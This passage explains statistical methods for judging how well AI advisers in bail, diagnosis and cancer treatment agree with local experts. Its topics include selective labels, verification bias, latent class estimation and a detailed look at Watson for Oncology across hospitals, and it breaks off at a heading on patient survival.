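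Outcomes can still mislead. Arrest records, for instance, leave out crimes the police never discovered and may include people who did nothing wrong. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* deals with this problem, known as label bias. Single outcomes also depend on luck. Prescribing an antibiotic for a 30% chance of infection may be sensible even if the patient turns out not to have one. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) allows doctors who treat suspected urinary infections to differ both in how accurately they judge a patient's risk and in how they weigh the consequences of treatment. Outcomes over many patients can show who judges the risk better, but not how much risk justifies a prescription.

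### Selective labels

Often the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A court learns whether a defendant will miss trial or commit another crime only if the defendant is free. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that bail complicates the problem, because the judge may set an amount that the defendant has to pay to be released. Which outcomes are missing therefore depends partly on who has money.

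Suppose a court handles 1,000 cases, and "fail" means missing trial or committing a new crime.

| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| AI would release | 620 (62 fail) | 100 (outcome unknown) |
| AI would detain | 80 (32 fail) | 200 (outcome unknown) |

Of the 700 people the judge released, 94 failed, or 13.4%. The AI would have released 720, including 100 whom the judge did not release. If none of those 100 had failed, the AI's failure rate would have been 8.6%, and if all of them had, it would have been 22.5%. The AI could therefore be better or much worse than the judge. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty with small loans. The company could easily check the AI where it was stricter than the loan officers, because the borrowers had received their loans and the company knew whether they had repaid.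 Where the AI was more lenient, no loan had been made, so there was no repayment record to check.

Filling the gap with the outcomes of released defendants whose records look the same can mislead, because the judge may have detained the others over something that isn't in the record, such as what a relative said in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible results for this situation. Getting a single figure requires assuming that release was effectively random among people with the same record, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of it.

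Another approach uses the experts' consistency. Child maltreatment hotlines learn the outcome only for calls that staff decide to investigate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines these observed outcomes with expert decisions in cases where the experts are consistent. In the paper's simulations, this approach performed best except in one known failure mode. It is risky if all the experts share a bias, because they would then be consistently wrong.

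### What random assignment can rescue

If a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, even in traits that nobody recorded. A lenient judge will release some people of the kind a strict judge detains, and their outcomes give some evidence of what the detained people would have done if released.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes an early method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a strict judge releases 70 of 100, and nine of those 70 fail. Evaluators take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 that the AI rates most dangerous. If fewer than nine of the remaining 70 fail, the AI has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The method gives no information about the ten defendants the lenient judge detained.

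A randomised trial of the advice itself can measure more. D’Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that is easiest to see in numbers. Judges decide 1,000 cases without the AI, release 700 people, and see 94 fail. They decide another 1,000 with the AI, release 690, and see 80 fail. Random assignment means that both groups should contain about the same number of people who would fail if released, so the judges with the AI must have detained about 14 more of them. They detained only ten more people in total. They therefore also detained about four fewer people who would have caused no trouble. (A real trial would need many more cases, because chance alone could easily produce a difference of 14.)

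This works for comparing judges who have the AI's advice with judges who don't. The trial can only narrow the range of estimates for how well the AI would do alone, because some of the people it would release are in jail in both groups.

Random assignment makes the experts within one court comparable, but defendants aren't randomly assigned to courts. Differences between courts in a table of sites can therefore still come from differences between their defendants.

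### Independent tests and verification bias

A biopsy or laboratory culture shows which side is wrong without waiting for the patient's outcome. Such tests cost money and some carry risks, so hospitals mostly order them for patients who already look ill. If the AI's result affects who gets tested, the AI's measured accuracy will be wrong, an error called verification bias.

Suppose an AI flags 100 of 1,000 patients. All 100 have biopsies, which find 60 cancers. Only 90 of the 900 unflagged patients have biopsies, which find four more. If evaluators count only the patients with biopsies, the AI's sensitivity is 60/64, or 94%, and its specificity is 86/126, or 68%. But if cancer is just as common among the unflagged patients who didn't have biopsies, the AI missed 40 cancers in total. Its sensitivity is then 60/100, or 60%, and its specificity is 860/900, or 96%.

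*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that this correction assumes nothing except the AI's result affected who had the test. If doctors chose the 90 because they looked ill, the other 810 patients probably have cancer less often, and the true sensitivity is between 60% and 94%. When the test is safe enough, it is best to choose the 90 at random. Otherwise, two hospitals that differ only in how readily they order biopsies could report very different accuracy for the same AI.

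### Blinded adjudication

Where no such test exists, evaluators can ask outside experts to judge the cases. The main drawback is the time this takes. If three specialists each spent ten minutes on every case, 500 cases would take them 250 hours in total.

Many evaluators save work by reviewing only the disagreements. Carey (2024), in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, reports on an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism at a New York network with 19 hospitals. The AI and the radiologists disagreed on 708 of 32,501 scans, and expert reviewers sided with the radiologist in 77% of those and with the AI in the rest. The AI was right in 37% of the cases where only it had reported a clot, while the radiologist was right in 85% of the cases where only the radiologist had reported one.

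The radiologists had seen the AI's result, so these are only the disagreements that remained after they considered its advice. Nobody knows how many correct or mistaken flags they had accepted. As with the FDA's 220 patients, reviewing only disagreements also missed any errors that both sides made. If 1% of the 31,793 agreements were wrong, the radiologists' errors would rise from 163 to about 480 and the AI's from 545 to about 860. Adding a random sample of a few hundred agreements makes the review much more informative for little extra work.

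The share of disagreements in which each side is right is also a poor way to compare sites. In the clinic and hospital example, the AI is right in 34% of disagreements at the clinic and 51% at the hospital, although its skill and the experts' skill are the same at both. This is because the AI gives more false alarms than the experts do, and false alarms make up a larger share of errors where fewer patients are ill.

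The reviewers shouldn't know which answer came from the AI or which site the case came from. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of intensive care patients, three senior specialists wrote their own diagnoses without seeing the models' answers. Cases on which they disagreed went to a wider team. The specialists based their initial diagnosis only on the information available at that point. This matters because an early decision can look foolish to someone who has read the whole file. In a comparison of sites, the reviewers should also come from elsewhere, since local specialists may share the habits being judged.

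### The crossed design

Adjudication doesn't directly show whether one site's experts are unusual, because each site's experts have judged different cases. A crossed design avoids this problem by having experts from every site judge the same cases.

Suppose an AI agrees with local experts in 90% of cases at one hospital and 70% at another. Evaluators collect 100 cases from the two hospitals, remove the original decisions, and have five experts from each hospital judge all of them. If the AI agrees with the first hospital's experts 81% of the time and the second's 79%, the original gap came mainly from differences in the hospitals' cases. If the rates are 88% and 68%, it came mainly from differences between the experts. The study takes 1,000 readings and also measures how much experts at the same hospital differ from one another, which evaluators can't measure from routine records when each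 case has only one reader.

von dem Knesebeck, Bönte and colleagues (2008), in *Country differences in the diagnosis and management of coronary heart disease*, show how far experts can differ on identical material. They filmed actors as patients with symptoms of heart disease and showed one film each to 384 primary care doctors, 128 in each of three countries. The script was the same everywhere, and the patient's age, sex and social status varied in a balanced way.

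| | US | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned coronary heart disease | 95% | 88% | 74% |
| Would order a test for it | 89% | 80% | 39% |
| Would prescribe suitable heart medication | 67% | 48% | 17% |

An AI that recommended a test for all of these patients would have agreed with 89% of the American doctors and 39% of the German ones. The German doctors were not necessarily worse, since some may have been postponing the test. They had an average of 5.5 minutes for a routine visit, compared with 18 in the US, and wanted to see the patient again after about six days instead of eleven.

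Experts within one profession can differ even more. In *Identifying clusters of raters with a common notion*, 61 people looked for acid damage to teeth, and the share of cases each called positive ranged from 12% to 90%. Two of the study's groups both said yes in about 71% of cases, but one scored 0.90 on the study's measure of accuracy and the other 0.81. How often an expert says yes is therefore a poor guide to skill, so it helps to include some cases with known answers in the shared set.

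The weakness of this design is that doctors respond to filmed or written cases instead of real patients. The doctors in the heart disease study couldn't examine anybody, and they may have treated the interview as a test of their knowledge. About 91% of the American and British doctors considered the patient typical of their practice, compared with 81% of the Germans, who watched a dubbed film. Written cases leave out more, because someone has already chosen which facts to include. That selection probably also helps a language model, which needs the patient described in text. A case that doesn't mention waiting lists or insurance may also hide legitimate reasons for local differences. *Design, validation and piloting of clinical vignettes*, which prepared cases for doctors in Spain, Chile and the US, tried to reduce such problems by testing the cases on similar doctors first, collecting answers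 anonymously, and asking doctors what they would do instead of testing their knowledge.

### The Hui-Walter method

Sometimes the only evidence is a table of what the AI and the experts decided, with no outcome, test or panel to check it against. A latent class model treats the truth as an unobserved variable and estimates how accurate each judge, human or AI, must be to produce the table. Hui and Walter showed that data from two judges at two sites can be enough to make this estimate.

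The proportions in each site's four cells add up to one, so three of them are free to vary, which makes six for the two sites. There are also six unknowns, namely the sensitivity and specificity of the AI, the sensitivity and specificity of the experts, and the two base rates. The method assumes that the AI and the experts are equally accurate at both sites, that they make errors independently once the truth is given, and that the base rates differ. Here are the cells for the clinic and the hospital:

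| | Both yes | AI only | Expert only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.886 |
| Hospital | 0.273 | 0.097 | 0.059 | 0.571 |

The calculation below rearranges Hui and Walter's solution. J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which equals a judge's rate of yes answers on positive cases minus its rate on negative cases.

1. Find how much each judge's rate of saying yes rises between the sites. The AI's rises from 0.090 to 0.370, or by 0.280. The experts' rises from 0.059 to 0.332, or by 0.273. If accuracy is the same at both sites, each rise equals the difference in base rates, d, multiplied by that judge's J.
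2. Find how much more often both say yes than they would if their answers were unrelated. At the clinic this is 0.035 − 0.090 × 0.059 = 0.0297, and at the hospital it is 0.273 − 0.370 × 0.332 = 0.1502. If errors are independent, the excess equals b(1 − b) times the two values of J, where b is the base rate.
3. Divide each excess by 0.280 × 0.273, which cancels both values of J. The results are k₁ = 0.388 for the clinic and k₂ = 1.964 for the hospital.
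4. Calculate d = 1/√((1 + k₂ − k₁)² + 4k₁) = 0.349.
5. The clinic's base rate is (1 − (1 + k₂ − k₁)d)/2 = 0.050, and the hospital's is 0.050 + 0.349 = 0.399.
6. J is 0.280/0.349 = 0.80 for the AI and 0.273/0.349 = 0.78 for the experts. A judge's false positive rate is its yes rate at the clinic minus 0.050 × J, which gives 0.05 for the AI and 0.02 for the experts. Adding J to the false positive rate gives the sensitivity.

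So the AI's sensitivity is 85% and its specificity is 95%, while the experts' are 80% and 98%. These are the values that produced the table.

The equations also have a mirror-image solution, because the square root in step 4 can be negative. In that solution, 95% of the clinic's patients and 60% of the hospital's are ill, sensitivity is 5% for the AI and 2% for the experts, and specificity is 15% for the AI and 20% for the experts. This solution fits the data exactly as well as the original. As *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* explains, if all the tests are terrible, positive results are a sign of health. Evaluators exclude this solution by requiring that at least one judge do better than guessing.

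Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of true cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis proven by culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The close match is encouraging, but the 362 patients came from the same sanatorium study, so the check wasn't fully independent.

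The problem in that example is unusually easy because the base rates, 3% and 72%, are so far apart. An analyst can treat the older test as correct, measure the new test's specificity where disease is rare and its sensitivity where disease is common, and get almost the same answer. Other settings need far more data. According to *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test would need about 50,000 samples to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within five percentage points.

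### If accuracy differs between the sites

The method assumes that the AI is equally accurate at both sites, which is often what the evaluators want to find out. Suppose the AI's sensitivity is 85% at the clinic and 65% at the hospital, with everything else unchanged. The method then estimates a single sensitivity of 63%, lower than the true value at either site. Because six unknowns can reproduce six proportions, the fit is perfect, and the evaluators could not tell from the output that the AI is failing only at the hospital.

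A third site helps with this. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* applied the method to COVID-19 tests in three groups of patients, which gives nine free proportions for seven unknowns. With two more proportions than unknowns, you can sometimes detect that a single set of accuracies doesn't fit all three groups.

Adding a third judge helps more because evaluators can then estimate each judge's accuracy separately at each site, if two local experts and the AI judge the same cases without seeing one another's answers. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) shows that three judges at a single site give seven free proportions for seven unknowns. A fourth judge leaves six extra proportions for checking the fit.

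Walter and Irwig's example is less reassuring than the counting suggests. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, and the model estimated their sensitivities at 76%, 64% and 75%. The standard errors were 11 to 17 percentage points because there were so few positive cases. The second radiologist also had more false positives, and may have been less accurate or used different criteria. But Walter and Irwig note that the other two could also have been making the same mistakes as each other.

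### If the AI and the experts make the same mistakes

Two tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, could plausibly make independent errors. This is much less plausible for an AI that learned from labels written by the same kind of experts it advises, because it will tend to miss what they miss.

In the example, if the AI and the expert make errors independently, they both miss the same 3% of positive cases. Suppose they instead both miss the same 9%, with each one's sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The Hui-Walter method then estimates the AI's sensitivity at 93% instead of 85% and the experts' at 88% instead of 80%. Cases that both miss look like healthy patients, so the estimated base rates also fall, from 40% to 36% at the hospital. The model again fits the data perfectly. A third site wouldn't expose the problem if the shared errors were equally common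 there, because the wrong model would fit its data too.

The best-known warning about this is *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004). Models can include terms for correlated errors, but the estimates are biased if those terms are wrong, and with only a few tests the data may not show which model is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of studies of schistosomiasis tests, reports that even ten tests are usually too few to distinguish the two forms of dependence it considers. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that the simple estimates "clearly have no basis" when errors aren't independent.

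Standard checks of fit don't reliably show which tests make correlated errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which had correlated errors. The checks identified the correct pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly identified the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. Ignoring the correlation typically raised the estimated sensitivity of the correlated tests by about nine points, and sometimes by as much as 40.

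Evaluators can do better by deciding which errors are likely to be related before they look at the data. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* compares four algorithms that search records for pneumonia, and adds terms for errors shared by particular pairs, such as the algorithms that use diagnosis codes and radiology reports. Evaluators can also repeat the calculation with several plausible amounts of shared error. If the AI looks better than the experts in every case, the conclusion is fairly safe.

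The most reliable remedy is to get the true answer for some cases. According to a National Institutes of Health summary of Albert and Dodd's later work, knowing the true answer for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed pattern of shared errors. A hospital that can afford only 100 independent tests should therefore select cases at random from both the agreements and the disagreements, with a known probability of selecting each case, and use the model for the rest.

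### Expert standards compared with biopsies

Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, tested several of these methods on 100 chest X-rays where the truth was known. Half came from patients with lung cancer confirmed by pathology, and half from people with normal CT scans. The researchers combined ten chest radiologists' readings of the X-rays in different ways and used each result as the reference standard for a commercial AI that looks for lung cancer.

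| Reference standard | Cancers the standard detected | AI's sensitivity | AI's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | All, by definition | 82.6% | 100% |
| Latent class model of ten experts | 72.6% | 97.4% | 90.0% |
| Most experienced expert | 70.2% | 87.0% | 86.6% |
| Majority of seven experts | 68.8% | 94.6% | 85.5% |
| Consensus of two experts | 62.2% | 97.5% | 83.5% |
| Consensus of three experts | 60.4% | 94.1% | 82.1% |

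The latent class model came closest to the truth. It had no false positives and missed the fewest cancers, but it still missed more than a quarter of the 50. No way of combining votes can recover a cancer that hardly any of the experts saw, and eight of the cancers weren't visible on the X-ray.

Judged by the majority of seven experts, the AI seemed to raise false alarms on about 15% of the X-rays they considered normal. But pathology and CT showed no false alarms, so those patients had cancer that the experts had missed. Every expert standard overstated the AI's sensitivity, however. Huh and colleagues suggest that this is because the AI learned from X-rays on which experts had marked visible cancers, so it misses some of the same cancers they do.

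The majority of nine experts found 68% of the cancers, barely more than the 65% that the majority of three found. *As if sand were stone* estimates that it takes about ten doctors, each right 81% of the time, to produce a standard that is 95% accurate, and calls that estimate optimistic. The X-ray results suggest that it is optimistic because extra experts add little when all of them miss the same cases.

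The study was small, and half of its patients had cancer, far more than in ordinary practice. Two of the researchers had received grants from the AI's manufacturer. But the comparison with pathology doesn't depend much on anyone's judgement, and it gives good reason to doubt that the AI's apparent false alarms at a site are really false when the only evidence is a panel of radiologists.

### Cases on which experts disagree

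Sometimes a reference standard is unreliable because the experts are nearly evenly split. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, compare this to tossing a biased coin. If 60% of doctors choose the majority answer in each case, another similar doctor should match it about 60% of the time. That doctor would have about a one in 60,000 chance of matching at least 80 of 100 such answers, compared with a 99% chance if 90% of doctors chose the majority answer. A low score may therefore be due to the cases rather than the person or AI judging them.

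One study used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for nine kinds of finding. Three other radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time on clear cases, where the five were unanimous or nearly so, and 63% of the time on contested cases, where they split three to two. For medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct, of 0.98 on the clear cases. That was more than 22 points above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the contested cases the radiologists fell to 0.72, slightly below the models' average of about 0.76. An evaluator who looked only at contested cases would have concluded that the models were as good as radiologists at this task, and missed that they were much worse on the clear cases.

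The same effect can create a gap between sites. If the radiologists' figures apply, a judge as good as they are would match a panel's majority in 89% of cases at a hospital where 80% of cases are clear and the rest are contested, but in only 76% at a hospital where 40% are clear. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how much the experts agreed. Doing this for a table of sites requires several experts to judge at least a sample of each site's cases.

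However, their model treats the majority's answer as correct, and the X-rays with confirmed cancers show that a large majority of experts can be wrong. When experts agree with each other and the AI doesn't, the experts are usually more likely to be right, but it is still worth checking some of those cases against a biopsy or a later outcome.

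## When local treatment practice differs: cancer care

Doctors who agree on a diagnosis may still choose different treatments, and a biopsy or an expert panel can't always show that one of them is mistaken. Researchers noticed such differences long before AI advised on treatment. According to *Attributing practice variation by its sources*, J. Alison Glover found in 1937 that rates of tonsil operations on British schoolchildren varied for no apparent reason.

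The best-known work on practice variation is John Wennberg's, which began by comparing small areas within Vermont. *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* recounts that the researchers found large differences between areas in hospital admissions, operations and spending per person, although Vermont is small, largely rural and fairly uniform. They had instead expected to find many places with too little care. Patients' needs didn't seem to explain the differences. Doctors were unsure when to use particular treatments, because few trials had tested them. Later studies in Maine found the same pattern.

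*Associations between utilization rates and patients' health* explains that Wennberg later sorted care into three kinds. Effective care has benefits that far outweigh its risks, so everyone who needs it should get it. Preference-sensitive care involves a choice between two or more accepted treatments. Supply-sensitive care depends on local capacity. Low agreement between an AI and local doctors is most worrying for effective care, because one side is probably wrong. Many cancer decisions, such as which of two similar drug combinations to use, are preference-sensitive.

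Wennberg accepted regional variation as warranted only if it came from differences in disease or in patients' preferences, according to *Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks*. The wider definition given earlier also allows for law and resources, since a doctor can't prescribe a drug that the regulator has not approved or that nobody will pay for. Both definitions are useful when an AI recommends such a drug, because the doctor is right to choose something else, but the patient may still be getting worse treatment than patients elsewhere. It is also easy to attribute too much variation to patients' preferences. *Ethical issues with geographical variations in the provision of health care services* points out that large differences between similar populations probably have some other cause.

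### One adviser in many hospitals

IBM began selling Watson for Oncology in about 2014. By 2017 more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it, according to an investigation by the health news site STAT, republished in Scientific American. Many hospitals compared Watson with their own doctors, and their studies are probably the fullest record of one AI adviser at many sites.

Zhou and colleagues give an average agreement rate of 81.5% for 1,807 patients in eight studies, counting both "Recommended" and "For Consideration" as matches. Counting only "Recommended", they found 52.7% for 2,463 patients in nine studies. The first figure doesn't match their counts by cancer stage, which give 84.2%. Either way, the average depends heavily on Manipal, which supplied more than half the patients. Using the Manipal board's original breast cancer decisions instead of its second review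 would lower the average by about seven percentage points.

For breast cancer alone, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* lists agreement rates from 23.2% to 93%. The 93% comes from Manipal's second review. The 23.2% comes from 95 patients in South Korea, where Watson's specificity rose from 21% to 80% when it also had the results of a gene test, so much of the disagreement there may have come from not having those results.

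Results for stomach cancer show that a site's country explains little about how often the AI agrees with local experts. The first figure below is the 49% from Gachon mentioned earlier, and the others come from the same review. In all of them, "For Consideration" counts as a match.

| Hospital | Patients | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gachon, South Korea (2017 study) | 185 | 49% |
| Gachon, South Korea (2019 study) | 65 | 87.7% |
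| Daegu, South Korea | 322 | 87.0% |
| Qingdao, China | 235 | 54.5% |
| A second Chinese hospital | 42 | 11.9% |

Agreement rates in the two Gachon studies differ by almost 39 percentage points, although the hospital, the disease and the matching rule were the same. One possible reason is that Watson influenced the doctors. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology among Patients* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) describes a board that made its final decision after seeing Watson's options. Another possible reason is the choice of patients. Choi and colleagues excluded people whose cancer had progressed after earlier drug treatment, as did the Daegu study, *The Fidelity of Artificial Intelligence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*. STAT reported that doctors disagree especially widely about such patients because there is less evidence on how to treat them.

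In 2017 Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tried Watson on 31 virtual patients. Tupasela and Di Nucci report that about 30% of its suggestions matched Danish best practice, about 30% were somewhat similar, and about 30% were completely different. The hospital decided not to buy it. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 50%, but even 50% is well below most published figures.

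### The Dutch test

Most of these studies used real patients, so their results mix the effects of differences in illness, insurance and medical habit. In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018) isolated the effect of guidelines by inventing 190 patients who had just had surgery for colon cancer and might need chemotherapy. Each patient had a different combination of the features that matter in the Dutch guideline, such as the tumour's stage and whether the patient could tolerate a particular drug.

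The researchers entered every case into Watson and compared its advice with the Dutch guideline, then with the main American one. The patients and Watson's answers were the same in both comparisons, so any difference between the results must come from the guidelines. The researchers flagged a case red if Watson recommended chemotherapy that the guideline did not support, and orange if Watson only listed such chemotherapy for consideration. They also scored each case for overall agreement, from −12 to +12.

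| | Against the Dutch guideline | Against the US guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Red flag | 69 cases (36%) | 0 |
| Orange flag only | 96 cases (51%) | 0 |
| No flag | 25 cases (13%) | 190 cases |
| Median score | +3 | +5 |
| Cases with the top score, +12 | 17 | 24 |
| Cases with a score of −4, the lowest found | 6 | 9 |

None of the flagged recommendations would be flagged under the American guideline. So when Watson suggested chemotherapy that a Dutch doctor would consider unnecessary, it was following American practice, and the fault, if there was one, was in using an American system in the Netherlands.

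But the scores improve only slightly, and more cases have the lowest score against the American guideline than against the Dutch one. A score also falls when Watson omits a treatment the guideline recommends, but the omission doesn't produce a flag. Anyone who saw only the flags would therefore think Watson followed the American guideline perfectly. The difference between the guidelines explains the unwanted chemotherapy but leaves much of the other disagreement unexplained.

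The test also can't show which guideline is better for patients, and Keikes and colleagues did not try to judge that. The Dutch guideline dated from 2014 and the American one from 2017, so part of the difference may be due to their age rather than their country. The researchers also had to adapt two of the Dutch criteria to fit Watson's form. The 36% is not an estimate for real Dutch patients, because the researchers chose the cases to cover every branch of the guideline. Of the 190 cases, 110 had stage II cancer, for which the Dutch guideline allows chemotherapy only in certain high-risk patients.

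Foreign guidelines aren't always the reason for a low agreement rate. At Gachon, the Korean doctors followed the American guideline at least as closely as Watson, an American product, did. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) compared the board's and Watson's choices with that guideline for 69 patients. The board's choice fitted the guideline in 97.1% of cases and Watson's in either 88.4% or 92.8% (the paper gives both figures).

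Even so, the board chose a treatment that Watson marked "Recommended" in only 46.4% of cases. This can happen because the guideline lists several acceptable treatments and Watson applied its own ranking to them. Kim and colleagues found that Watson ranked older drug combinations above ones that included oxaliplatin or bevacizumab. Replacing the American guideline with a Korean one might not have changed that ranking.

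### Counting equivalent drugs as matches

Sometimes two countries use different drugs for the same purpose. Evaluators can test how much this affects agreement by counting the drugs as equivalent and recalculating. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, which covered 165 patients with advanced lung cancer at a Beijing hospital. Watson agreed with the doctors on 121 of them. Of the 44 disagreements, 18 involved icotinib and 10 involved nedaplatin. China had approved both drugs but the US had not approved either, so Watson never suggested them.

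Watson did offer gefitinib, which works like icotinib, and cisplatin, which is related to nedaplatin. Counting these pairs as matches turns 28 disagreements into agreements. A study of stomach cancer in Qingdao allows the same calculation. In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that 55 of 107 disagreements involved S-1 plus oxaliplatin, a combination common in East Asia. Watson offered a similar combination with capecitabine in place of S-1.

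| Study | Local treatment | Agreement as first counted | Agreement with equivalents counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, Beijing | Icotinib or nedaplatin | 121 of 165 (73.3%) | 149 of 165 (90.3%) |
| Stomach cancer, Qingdao | S-1 plus oxaliplatin | 128 of 235 (54.5%) | 183 of 235 (77.9%) |

The Beijing figure may be slightly too high, because elsewhere in the paper Yao and colleagues count 16 patients on icotinib instead of 18. The researchers also chose which drugs to treat as equivalent after seeing the disagreements, and counting drugs as equivalent can only raise the agreement rate. It would be safer for pharmacologists who haven't seen the results to draw up the list. They might not accept every pair. Yao and colleagues cite evidence that nedaplatin is less toxic than cisplatin and that patients live longer on it. If that is right, the two drugs aren't equivalent and the Chinese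 doctors had the better option.

The 90.3% counts a case as agreement if Watson marked the doctors' treatment either "Recommended" or "For Consideration". The treatment was marked "Recommended" in only five of the 165 cases, so counting those alone would reduce agreement to 3%. That figure is so low mostly because of drug approval and dates. Watson's first choice was often a newer drug, such as an immunotherapy, that American doctors could prescribe and Chinese doctors at the time could not. The version of Watson was from 2019, and the patients had entered hospital between 2014 and 2018.

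### Sorting the reasons for disagreement

Hospitals in several countries reported similar reasons for departing from Watson's advice. *Physicians' Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment* (Emani, Rui and colleagues), which IBM funded, mentions high costs and national guidelines in Mexico, and a preference for non-US guidelines in Thailand. The table sorts the main reasons by how well they justify the local doctors' choices. "Contestable" means that an outside expert could reasonably ask for a justification, and "avoidable" means that better software or data would remove the disagreement.

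| | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The regulator has not approved the drug | Chinese doctors could not prescribe CDK4/6 inhibitors, a newer type of breast cancer drug |
| Legitimate | Insurance does not cover the drug and the patient cannot pay | Three patients at Gachon refused a biologic drug |
| Legitimate | The patient prefers something else | Three patients at Gachon wanted to join a clinical trial |
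| Contestable | The patient is old or frail | Beijing doctors gave some patients of about 80 one drug instead of two |
| Contestable | National guidelines differ | Dutch and American rules on chemotherapy after colon surgery |
| Contestable | Doctors weigh the evidence differently | Danish doctors distrusted some of the American studies behind Watson's advice |
| Avoidable | Watson lacks a standard local drug | S-1 in Korea and China |
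| Avoidable | Watson ignores a relevant fact | A Gachon patient had already responded well to the combination that the board chose |

Using age to choose a treatment is contestable because it can reflect either an assessment of the patient or a blanket rule. A doctor who examines an 80-year-old with failing kidneys has good reason to use a milder treatment, but a department that gives everyone over 80 the milder treatment may be depriving some of them of months of life. An agreement table doesn't show which of these happened, but the patients' records often do.

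The reasons vary greatly in importance between studies. Two unapproved drugs account for 64% of the disagreements in the Beijing lung cancer study. The 2026 review summarises a Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients in which doctors attributed only 11% of disagreements to treatments unavailable in China and another 8% to treatments missing from Watson. They attributed 48% to their own clinical judgement and 33% to Watson's departures from the American guideline. If those doctors were right, better localisation would have removed about a fifth of the disagreements.

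Doctors' explanations need checking because they are judging their own decisions. It is easier to admit that a drug was too expensive than that the department has always done things a certain way. An outside reviewer can check claims about approval and cost against official lists, but "clinical judgement" could cover anything from a well-founded decision to a mistake.

Agreement can also fall when insurance gives patients more access to modern treatment. The same review describes a Korean study in which agreement on metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after national insurance began to pay for biologic drugs. The doctors started using the drugs, while Watson continued to favour treatments without them. This disagreement was avoidable because Watson was out of date, but a reviewer might record the cause as "reimbursement" and call the disagreement legitimate.

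### The case against Watson itself

STAT's investigation suggests that some of the disagreement came from flaws in Watson. The published studies that Watson showed beside its recommendations did not determine them. Its training at Memorial Sloan Kettering reflected the treatments doctors there preferred and did not account for whether their patients had lived longer. STAT's reporters watched three of the hospital's specialists decide what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer after six rounds of chemotherapy had failed. The specialists had little evidence to go on but had to choose a recommendation anyway.

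Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in Busan, South Korea, reported the clearest apparent error. He told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and showed as evidence a study of patients whose cancer had. Insurance rules and Korean custom can't explain this mismatch. However, this is one doctor's account, and nobody counted how often it happened.

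The Danish complaint is harder to classify. One doctor told Tupasela and Di Nucci that a third of Watson's advice was "seriously flawed", and that American doctors valued studies that Europeans would discard. The Danish doctors trusted Nordic research more, partly because Nordic cancer registries cover the whole population. Watson's advice was worse if the American studies were weaker, but the difference was legitimate if both readings of the evidence were reasonable. IBM did not reveal how Watson scored studies, so the doctors couldn't check which was true.

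IBM replied to STAT that hospitals could customise Watson to fit local treatments, drug supplies and budgets, and that new tools had made this faster and cheaper. The recalculated rates from Beijing and Qingdao support IBM's view for those hospitals, because adding two or three treatments removed more than half of the disagreements. Customisation is a weaker answer to Kang's example and to the cases in which Watson departed from the American guideline.

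Localisation also makes the agreement rate less informative. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok follows Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, and the manager of its Watson programme said in a STAT article published in Scientific American that doctors saw little point in hearing advice they had just taught the system. The manager thought the localised version was far more useful at a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, where doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Those patients may well have received better care than before, but the near-perfect agreement mainly shows that the doctors relied on Watson, and they were also the doctors least able to notice its mistakes.

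### Did patients who received Watson's treatments live longer?

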